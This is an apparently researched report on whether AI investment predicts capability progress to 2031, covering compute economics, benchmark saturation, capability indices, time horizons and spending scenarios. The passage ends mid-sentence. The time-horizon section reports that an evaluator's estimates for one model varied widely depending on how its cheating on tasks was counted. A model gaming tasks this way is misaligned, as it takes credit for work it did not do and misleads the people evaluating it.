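# Does AI investment predict capability progress over the next five years?

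## The claim that spending buys capability

Building and running an AI system such as ChatGPT takes a very large amount of arithmetic, known as compute. The developer first trains a model by having chips repeatedly adjust its billions of internal numbers (parameters) until it predicts text well. Further rounds of training reward the model for solving problems. After release, chips have to run the model again for every user request. Researchers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips of equal power, usually "H100-equivalents", named after a data-center chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

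Companies pay for much of their compute before any customer pays them. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for the largest technology companies now means mainly AI chips, the data centers that house them and the power supply. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the latest company results and found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 and plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Their third-quarter spending equaled 84% of their total for 2024.

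The companies spend on this scale because they expect more compute to yield more capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes this expectation as a bet. If more compute does yield more capable systems, and the gains are regular enough, someone who knows the budgets could work out roughly how capable AI will be at the end of 2031. Those conditions are separate, but people who argue about AI spending tend to conflate them.

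### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the boldest version of the claim. In his February essay *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute (the compute that runs a model for its users). He added that developers can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

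His evidence is the scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to the compute, parameters and data used in training. He says these curves are accurate over many orders of magnitude. But the error they measure is usually in predicting the next piece of text, and the curves do not show how that error relates to "intelligence".

Written out, with $I$ for intelligence and $R$ for resources, the claim is

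$$I = a + b\log_{10} R$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that someone has to estimate from past models. Every tenfold increase in $R$ adds the same amount, $b$. Every doubling adds about $0.30b$, whatever the starting point. Suppose for a moment that the price of resources stays put. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion then buys one step of $b$ for an extra $9 billion. The next step of the same size costs an extra $90 billion, and the one after that $900 billion, which is more than the four companies above plan to spend in 2026. So equal gains need multiplied spending. A company that raised its budget by a fixed sum each year would see its progress slow down, and one that wants steady progress has to multiply its budget by the same factor year after year (or wait for compute to get cheaper).

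On its own, the log claim is rather discouraging to an investor, but Altman offsets it with two other observations. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Because of the second observation, he sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. He offers no measurement of that value, though it needs one more than anything else in the essay.

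*AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives rough values of $b$ for two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems. The recent gain per tenfold increase in compute is 14% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and 19% on Math Level 5, a set of mathematics problems. At that rate, a doubling of compute would go with a gain of about 4% on GPQA. Scores can't exceed 100%, so this linear trend must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

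Intelligence has no agreed unit, and whether its relation to compute is logarithmic depends on the unit used. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute doubled the length of the tasks a model could finish, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Each increase would add one doubling, which fits Altman's description of equal steps, but the number of hours added would grow each time. People who speak of "diminishing returns" to compute are therefore assuming a scale, usually without saying so.

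### Guarantee, necessity, company, forecast

"Spending buys capability" can mean that spending guarantees capability gains, that gains are impossible without it, that spending and capability have risen together so far, or that spending is enough to forecast capability. Evidence for one of these claims can have no bearing on the others.

Altman's phrase about arbitrary amounts of money comes close to guaranteeing that more spending brings gains. That is too strong, because spending can rise simply because prices do. Amazon raised its 2026 capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion and cited rising memory costs, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* (2026). To the extent that higher prices explain the increase, the extra $20 billion buys no additional machines. A defender could instead claim that resources guarantee gains, which is closer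 to what the logarithm expresses, but a forecast that starts from dollars must then also account for prices.

The main evidence against spending being necessary is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Altman himself reports that the price per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Prices are an imperfect guide to cost, but the cost of running chips did not fall nearly that much over the same period, so better methods and smaller models probably account for much of the drop. Epoch AI argues, however, that the most important innovations are those that let developers use more compute, and there is some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find them. If so, a freeze in spending would also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI calls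 this a key uncertainty and acknowledges that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

The best-supported of the four claims is that spending and capability have risen together. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that using more compute, power and data in training has consistently led to better performance. But the association is looser than smooth scaling curves suggest. Epoch AI cites an $R^2$ of 0.45 between training compute and GPQA scores across many different models, so differences in compute account for slightly less than half of the variation in scores. The rest comes from other differences between models, such as their architecture, data and training methods. The fit is much tighter among models from one company that only scales up a fixed recipe.

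Even a tight correlation between spending and capability would not show which causes the other. Altman argues for continued investment on the grounds that better models earn more, so investors fund larger ones. Some of the historical correlation must come from this effect of capability on spending. Both have also risen steeply for years, so they would correlate even if they were largely unrelated.

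Spending can predict capability if the past ratio between them holds for another five years, whatever the reason. But a forecast needs an amount and a date, so even a guarantee that spending will eventually produce some gain would not be enough. According to Epoch AI, extending the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. That is encouraging, but it is a success at forecasting compute, and predicting capability requires a further step.

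The simplest form of the forecasting claim is the investment-only forecast. It uses only projected spending as input and assumes that past conversion rates will hold: the compute a dollar buys will follow its past trend, methods will improve at their past pace, and a given increase in compute will yield the same gain in measured ability. The method is deliberately minimal, which makes it useful because each way it fails points to a conversion rate that changed.

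### From dollars to use

The forecast has to go through several conversions to get from a budget to something that a person does with an AI system. It starts from a projection of spending, such as the average of analyst estimates that Fortune (2026) reported in July, which put the four largest spenders at nearly $950 billion in 2027. Such a projection can fail before any conversion begins if the funding stops. A Reuters analysis, relayed in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), found that five large technology companies had $556.9 billion in capital spending and $542.9 billion in operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. Companies whose capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow depend on reserves, lenders or shareholders. In November, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut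 within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

Spending adds computing power when a manufacturer delivers the chips and a builder finishes a data center to house them. Late deliveries or higher prices can keep spending from adding as much computing power as planned. Fitzgerald notes, for instance, that Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Forecasters often express growth at this stage as a doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year.

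Chips provide compute only when they have electricity and are running workloads. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the best current capability, divides its compute between training final models, running experiments (research trials that mostly never reach the public) and inference for users. Buying more chips doesn't advance research if they sit idle waiting for power, or if the company uses so many to serve paying customers that too few are left for research. Some chips also go to companies that aren't frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts, according to *AI in 2030*. Because this share is small, training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for some years, but they could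 also grow more slowly.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a new method needs a third of the operations for the same result, effective compute triples on the same chips. Algorithmic progress can slow when researchers run short of ideas, and it can also jump. Reasoning models, which use extra compute on intermediate steps before they answer, made inference compute far more productive from late 2024 on. Epoch AI points out that many researchers had foreseen the need for something like this, but acknowledges that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict.

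Tests measure the capability that effective compute produces. The following chapters mainly use two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, fitted from results on many benchmarks so that models can be compared even when they were tested on different ones. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour, even if the model needs only four minutes. Its 80% time horizon is shorter. The link between effective compute and measured capability is fragile while models score no better than chance on a test, because nobody can tell how much more compute they need before they start to improve.

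The last conversion is from capability to use. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and people can share work with one in different ways. "Interaction mode" here means who starts the work, how long the agent runs alone, through what channel, and where a person checks the work. A programmer who approves each suggested line is using a different mode from one who assigns a job in the evening and reads the finished code at breakfast, possibly with the same model. Capability limits which modes are available, but cost, law or distrust may keep people well short of that limit.

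In an example with invented numbers, spending triples, a dollar buys twice as much compute as before, and better methods make each operation three times as effective. Effective compute then rises 3 × 2 × 3 = 18-fold, or 1.26 powers of ten. If past models gained 10 index points per tenfold increase, the forecast is a gain of 12.6 points. If spending grows by half instead of tripling, effective compute rises 9-fold and the gain is 9.5 points, only about three fewer than forecast. But if the spending forecast was right and the new models gain 5 points per tenfold increase instead of 10, the gain is 6.3 points, half the forecast. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors about spending, but an error about the slope changes the forecast gain in full proportion, even when budgets are known exactly.

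### A baseline, or one path among several

*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, makes the fullest case for extending the trends. It follows the same reasoning, arguing that compute can keep growing exponentially to 2030 if investment keeps growing, and that capability will follow because progress on existing benchmarks is fairly predictable from compute. The largest models of 2030 would then use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Epoch AI treats this as the default that other forecasts have to argue against. It does not claim to know when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, and it presents its capability predictions as a minimum, limited to tasks where models already show progress. Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the four big spenders, commissioned the work, though Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its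 own. Altman's interest is more obvious, since his company has to raise the money.

Bengio and colleagues are more reserved. They find current trends consistent with continued improvement, but think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. They cite shortages of data and energy as possible causes of a slowdown.

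Epoch AI considered both obstacles and thought them surmountable. In its summary of the study, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, it estimates that public human-written text will last until at least 2027, with machine-generated data to follow, and that electrical power is unlikely to hold training back before 2028. After that, it expects solutions such as solar power with batteries or off-grid gas generation. This is a reasonable case for the next year or two, but a forecast to the end of 2031 extends several years past both dates and depends on supplies of data and power that mostly do not exist yet.

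## Choosing what to measure and writing a question that can be scored

A forecast of AI capability for the end of 2031 needs a measure that will still be available then. In the worked example above, a tenfold increase in compute raised the index by 10 points. A forecaster who picks another measure has to estimate how it changes with compute, and may reach a different view on whether progress is slowing down.

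The main candidates are prediction error, the score on a single benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, the time horizon, and the quality of a model's output on real work. Prediction error is the easiest to extrapolate but the furthest from anything people care about. It falls smoothly as compute grows, toward a floor that exists because text is partly unpredictable. It misses much of what the later rounds of training add. A figure means little without the exact test text, and companies seldom publish a figure for their best models. A company could forecast its own prediction error for 2031, but outsiders would probably have no way to score the forecast.

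### How a benchmark wears out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult original mathematics problems. When it was released in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's new flagship model. Epoch AI had corrected the set in between, so the two scores aren't based on exactly the same problems. Still, someone who had chosen Tier 4 in mid-2025 as the measure for a 2031 forecast would have had almost no room left on the scale after 14 months.

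A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that the differences between them vanish in the noise. This happens well before anyone reaches 100%. Let $C$ be a model's capability and $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The expected score $p$ usually follows an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope $\alpha$ sets how fast scores change with capability around that point. At a score of $p$, one extra point of capability raises the score by about $\alpha p(1-p)$, which is $0.25\alpha$ at 50% but only $0.048\alpha$ at 95%. With the same noise in the score, an estimate of capability is therefore about five times as uncertain at 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath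 Tier 4, in which a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post warns that its curves rest on very simplified assumptions.

Of two equally difficult benchmarks, the one with the steeper slope stays useful for less time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21. Expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the top model's expected score would rise from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

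Five years at the same pace would add 70 points. For even a benchmark as gradual as WeirdML to cover that range, the best model would have to score about 6% at the start and about 94% at the end. Finding a benchmark of exactly the right difficulty would take luck, so a single benchmark is a reasonable target for only a year or two.

### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, records what it has done and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

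OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra's harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and that these changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That is a fair defense if the goal is to measure what a customer gets, but a forecast that compares companies or years needs one fixed harness. Otherwise, improvements in the harness will look like improvements in the model.

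Less obvious choices about how a test is run and scored can also affect a comparison. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. The scores included partial credit. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

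On a benchmark of spreadsheet questions, OpenAI counted a question as correct only if Astra answered it correctly in all five attempts, and reported a score of 62.5%. Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right, to about 91%, if all questions are equally hard and its errors are random ($0.91^5 \approx 0.62$).

Developers can also train on material similar to public tests, deliberately or not. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, extended it with held-out tasks. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the original and 61.8% on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3%, but moved from the lowest score among the five leading models to the highest. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests aren't enough, and the new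 tasks may be harder. But harder tasks would explain a general drop in scores better than they would explain the change in ranking.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A combined index can remain useful after individual benchmarks in it no longer are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The ECI grew out of Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind funded and that DeepMind researchers collaborated on.

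The method applies the S-shaped curve above to every benchmark and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, both with a slope of 0.1. Its capability is then about 14 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's. If a new model scores 60% on the hard test, its capability is about 4 points above that test's difficulty, and therefore 18 points above the old model's. The new model would score around 96% on the easy test, which would add little information about its capability. As long as some models have taken both the old and the new tests, the scale can continue after the old tests have saturated.

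Epoch AI fits the ECI using only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about how capability relates to compute, release date or company. Any relation between compute and the ECI is therefore a finding rather than something built into the method, which is important when forecasting from investment.

The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other measures need not rise linearly with it. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI chart becomes an exponential curve on the time horizon chart. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two charts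 are essentially the same picture and that neither really measures capability. This is a good objection to inferring an acceleration from the shape of a single curve. It matters less for the question of whether a model will pass a given ECI score by a given date, since stretching the axis doesn't change the answer.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The fit now produces a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty. A model's ECI is the mean of its range, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each draw from the fit contains a value for every model, so one can count how often one model has a higher value than another, which is more informative than checking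 whether their intervals overlap. The intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because they fix the scale.

The statistical model also assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach either end of a benchmark's range. Under that assumption, a capability estimate based on a score of 95% is about 2.3 times as imprecise as one based on a score of 50%, so saturation does less harm than in the toy model.

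Benchmark saturation can still disrupt the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a future model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would not get an ECI score until someone built harder tests. The index can probably last until 2031, but only if people keep building harder tests as models improve and Epoch AI keeps publishing it.

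Published scores can also change. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 166. Epoch AI fits all models jointly, so new results can shift the score of a model that hasn't changed. Two points hardly matter over five years, but they could decide a question if the score is close to the threshold.

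A single score also hides differences between fields. Astra led the overall index in September and scored 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. A rival composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, reversed the overall order, with Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Astra at 61.2 in OpenAI's own table.

Splitting the index up can make its estimates less stable. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside rebuild of the index, uses four dimensions and adds human baselines. It finds that on "fluid intelligence" AI models have likely passed average humans but still trail human experts. However, four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moves the dates for overtaking the human groups by between a few months and years.

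### Hours of human work

The time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands and has no ceiling in principle, but in practice testers can't measure it far beyond the longest tasks in the test set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper extrapolated to a horizon of over a month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. To confirm a horizon like that, testers need tasks of about that length and must time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work, so the measure can remain usable for five years only if somebody funds this testing.

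Horizons can also differ by a large factor depending on the kind of task and on whose completion times set the standard. Someone who knows a code base well finishes a job faster than a newcomer, so a model that succeeds at the job is credited with a shorter horizon if the expert's time is the standard. In three extra experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks, the researchers found little evidence of slower progress, but they could not rule out meaningfully slower progress across the full range of software engineering work.

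The treatment of cheating can make even more difference. In 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate, although the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. So a question about the time horizon in 2031 has to specify how to count cheating, along with the success rate and the set of tasks.

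### Work that an employer would accept

Most people who ask about AI progress want to know what AI can do at work. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't reliably show this. *Benchmarking real work*, another LessWrong post, offers one explanation, based on evidence it calls anecdotal. Models tend to do better on tasks where they can judge their own success. Many benchmark tasks are like this, so benchmarks overstate what models can do on other tasks.

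Epoch AI has tried this on its own jobs. In its first attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a set of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, and he forecast that they would no longer fail them all by the end of the decade.

In a larger round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models had to gather context and use tools, and that staff graded the output manually by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the rubric on average. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page, the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed in the more open-ended aspects.

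On November 17, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. Epoch AI is one small employer, and another might have accepted lower-quality work. But Epoch AI also publishes the ECI, so it had no obvious reason to make the top-scoring models look bad.

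The result shows that a high ECI doesn't yet guarantee work that a demanding employer would accept. Models may still be improving at such work, but a pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of that progress. A model that improved from meeting 65% of a rubric to meeting 90% might still fail. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model fully solved only 3% of the 91 tasks in another knowledge-work benchmark. A forecaster who uses work quality as a measure should record partial scores as well as passes.

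Broader tests of paid work exist, but their scores rise fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete at professional quality, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it rose from 2.5% to 16% within eight months. If the score kept rising along an S-shaped curve at that rate, it would pass 90% about 15 months later. Some of the gain may have come from the test set-up, which now includes a second AI agent that criticizes the first one's work before submission.

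Reaching 90% would not mean that AI had taken over the occupations involved, either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but find the tasks too well-defined and self-contained to show that AI could automate a profession from end to end. Benchmark tasks are like this partly because tests need to be fair. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers took coding tasks from large open-source projects, where all communication is public, and checked that none of the tasks required private knowledge, conditions that few offices meet.

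Measuring real work also requires human graders, which makes it the most expensive target to maintain. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D model that a judge could catch only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't catch it. GDPval has no fixed ceiling, because graders compare the model's work with a human expert's, and OpenAI could later replace the expert's work with a stronger model's. But scores from before and after that change would not be directly comparable. Work quality is still the most meaningful target for 2031, if someone keeps the tasks and the grading standard fixed for five years.

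### A question with an answer

The question "Will AI be much better by 2031?" has no answer that an optimist and a skeptic would both have to accept. More careful wording often has the same problem. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Two people who had bet on that definition could still disagree about whether AI had met it, because they could interpret "most" differently.

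*What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, is much better. It names a measure, a source and a deadline of December 31, 2026. If Epoch AI revises its method, the person who settles the question uses the latest official scores, and may adjust them if their meaning has changed. This clause was needed, because the November 4 revision came eight weeks before the deadline. A five-year question may span several revisions, so it is safer to leave less to that person's judgment.

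The vague question could become:

> Will any AI model released by December 31, 2031 have a general ECI of at least 240 on Epoch AI's list of March 31, 2032? If Epoch AI has changed the scale, the model's score must be at least 5.5 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as GPT-5's is. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, a person named in advance will apply its November 2026 method to the public benchmark scores. That person will waive the rule requiring four scores between 10% and 90% if no new model meets it.

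The three-month delay gives Epoch AI time to test models that come out in December. The factor of 5.5 is $(240-130)/(150-130)$, which stays the same if Epoch AI only shifts or stretches the scale. The waiver would make the estimate rough, but without it the question might go unanswered because models had become too good for the available tests.

The threshold of 240 comes from the simplest baseline, a straight line that starts at 166 in September 2026 and rises 14 points a year for 5.3 years. The starting score and yearly gain both predate the November revision, so anyone who adopts the question should first recompute the line on the new scale. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, the top score would be about 198. With a threshold of 190, the answer would be "yes" at either pace, which would reveal little about which forecast was better.

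Someone who only extends the line would give about a 50% probability of a yes at 240. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A 50% forecast therefore scores 0.25 whatever happens, while an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A good score on one question could easily be luck, so it helps to ask the same question at 200, 220 and 260, and for earlier years.

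## Turning a spending forecast into a compute forecast

The straight line to an ECI of 240 assumes that whatever has raised the index will keep growing at its recent pace. Compute is the easiest part of that to forecast, because companies order chips and sign leases long before the chips run. For a single developer, the new compute that arrives in a year is roughly

$$\text{new compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{share spent on chips} \times \text{compute per dollar} \times \text{developer's share}$$

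The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. Chips keep running for several years after they are bought, so the stock in use is the sum of recent purchases.

### What counts as spending

Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders' capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. PYMNTS, which also counts Oracle, reports that the five companies' capex rose 118%, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. Part of the difference comes from Oracle and part from accounting, since Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long rentals that companies book much like purchases). Either definition works, but a forecaster who switches between them can make growth look much faster or slower than it was.

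Growth over two years is a more reliable guide than growth in a single quarter. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026, an increase of about 70% a year.

Oracle plans to spend $90–95 billion in its fiscal year 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026, a Financial Times figure relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding these plans to those of the original four companies gives a total of about $900–920 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI (Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter), but the total leaves out Chinese companies and smaller cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Frontier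 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, projected that total AI capex would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion this year, and that still looks like a fair starting point.

The companies have so far described their 2027 spending only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet, Google's parent, expects its capex to rise "significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for the four companies. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion. Relative to the midpoint of this year's planned spending, those figures imply growth of 37% and at most 59%, both below 70%.

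But companies other than these four are now spending heavily too. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, and adding that to Fitzgerald's figure raises the growth rate from 37% to 56%. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter to late October, up 110% from a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), sales to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) grew 71%, while sales to all other data center customers grew 195% and now make up 44% of the total.

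Adding capex to compute rental costs can count the same machine twice. SpaceX buys chips, which is capex, and then rents many of them to Anthropic, which reports the rent as a compute cost. Capex is the right input for estimating the world's total compute, and rental bills are better for working out who uses it.

### From dollars to running chips

In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. As long as that split is stable, it doesn't affect how fast hardware purchases grow. A shift from 65% to 75% would produce a one-time increase of about 15% in the hardware bought. Companies have to build data centers before they can fill them, so an unusually large share for construction may mean that they will buy more chips later.

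Compute per dollar matters more because it compounds. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending grows by 70% a year, new compute grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 a year. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute actually grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2025, when the hyperscalers' capex rose by 70%. Either AI chips delivered almost 60% more compute per dollar than the year before, or they took a larger share of total spending, and probably both happened to some degree.

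A forecaster shouldn't rely too heavily on 2025, because the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. But prices could also fall, since Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%. If competition cut that margin to 50% and production costs stayed the same, Nvidia's prices would fall by about half, and each dollar spent on its chips would buy about twice as much compute without any improvement in the technology.

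Chips take time to install after they are sold. The world's chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay reduces the amount of compute running at any given time but doesn't change its growth rate. A lengthening delay also slows growth. If the delay goes from one quarter to two in a year when the total stock sold triples, running compute grows only about 2.3-fold. Installation has been getting faster, though. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut it from about three months to weeks during 2025, and Nvidia claims that its largest customers got its new Vera Rubin systems running in about a month.

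### Five more years at 70%

If spending grows 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it reaches $14 trillion in 2031 ($1.7^5 \approx 14.2$). If price-performance also improves 30% a year, the world would add 53 times as much compute in 2031 as in 2026.

On the 70% path, capex would reach $14 trillion in 2031. That is roughly an eighth of what the world produces today, since $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output, according to Epoch AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that generative AI as a whole earns nearly $200 billion a year. Just to equal capex in 2031, that revenue would have to grow 70-fold, multiplying by about 2.3 each year for five years. AI companies have recently grown faster than that, but from a far smaller base. The 70% path therefore requires AI to be transforming the economy well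 before 2031, so using it to predict such a transformation is circular.

The table compares it with a path on which spending growth fades (70%, 50%, 35%, 20%, then 10%) and one on which spending stays at $1 trillion. The starting stock is Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them sold that year. The calculation assumes that purchases in 2026 are 2.2 times those of 2025 and that no chips are retired.

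| Path of spending, 2026–2031 | Spending in 2031 | New compute, 2031 against 2026 | World stock, end of 2031 against end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% every year | $14 trillion | 53 times | 57 times |
| Growth fades | $4.5 trillion | 17 times | 26 times |
| Flat | $1 trillion | 3.7 times | 8 times |

Even if spending stays flat, the stock of compute grows eightfold, because companies keep adding better chips to the ones they have. Spending paths that differ 14-fold by the end produce stocks that differ only sevenfold. The fading path is the most plausible of the three, although revenue would still have to grow a steep 86% a year to match capex.

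### Headroom inside the world total

Frontier developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Even then, it had only 10–15% of the world's operational compute. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI guesses that their frontier laboratories use only about half of what the two companies own. The rest runs advertising and video recommendations or, at Google, serves cloud customers.

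So the leaders can grow by taking a bigger slice. Epoch AI works this through with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. After $t$ years their share is

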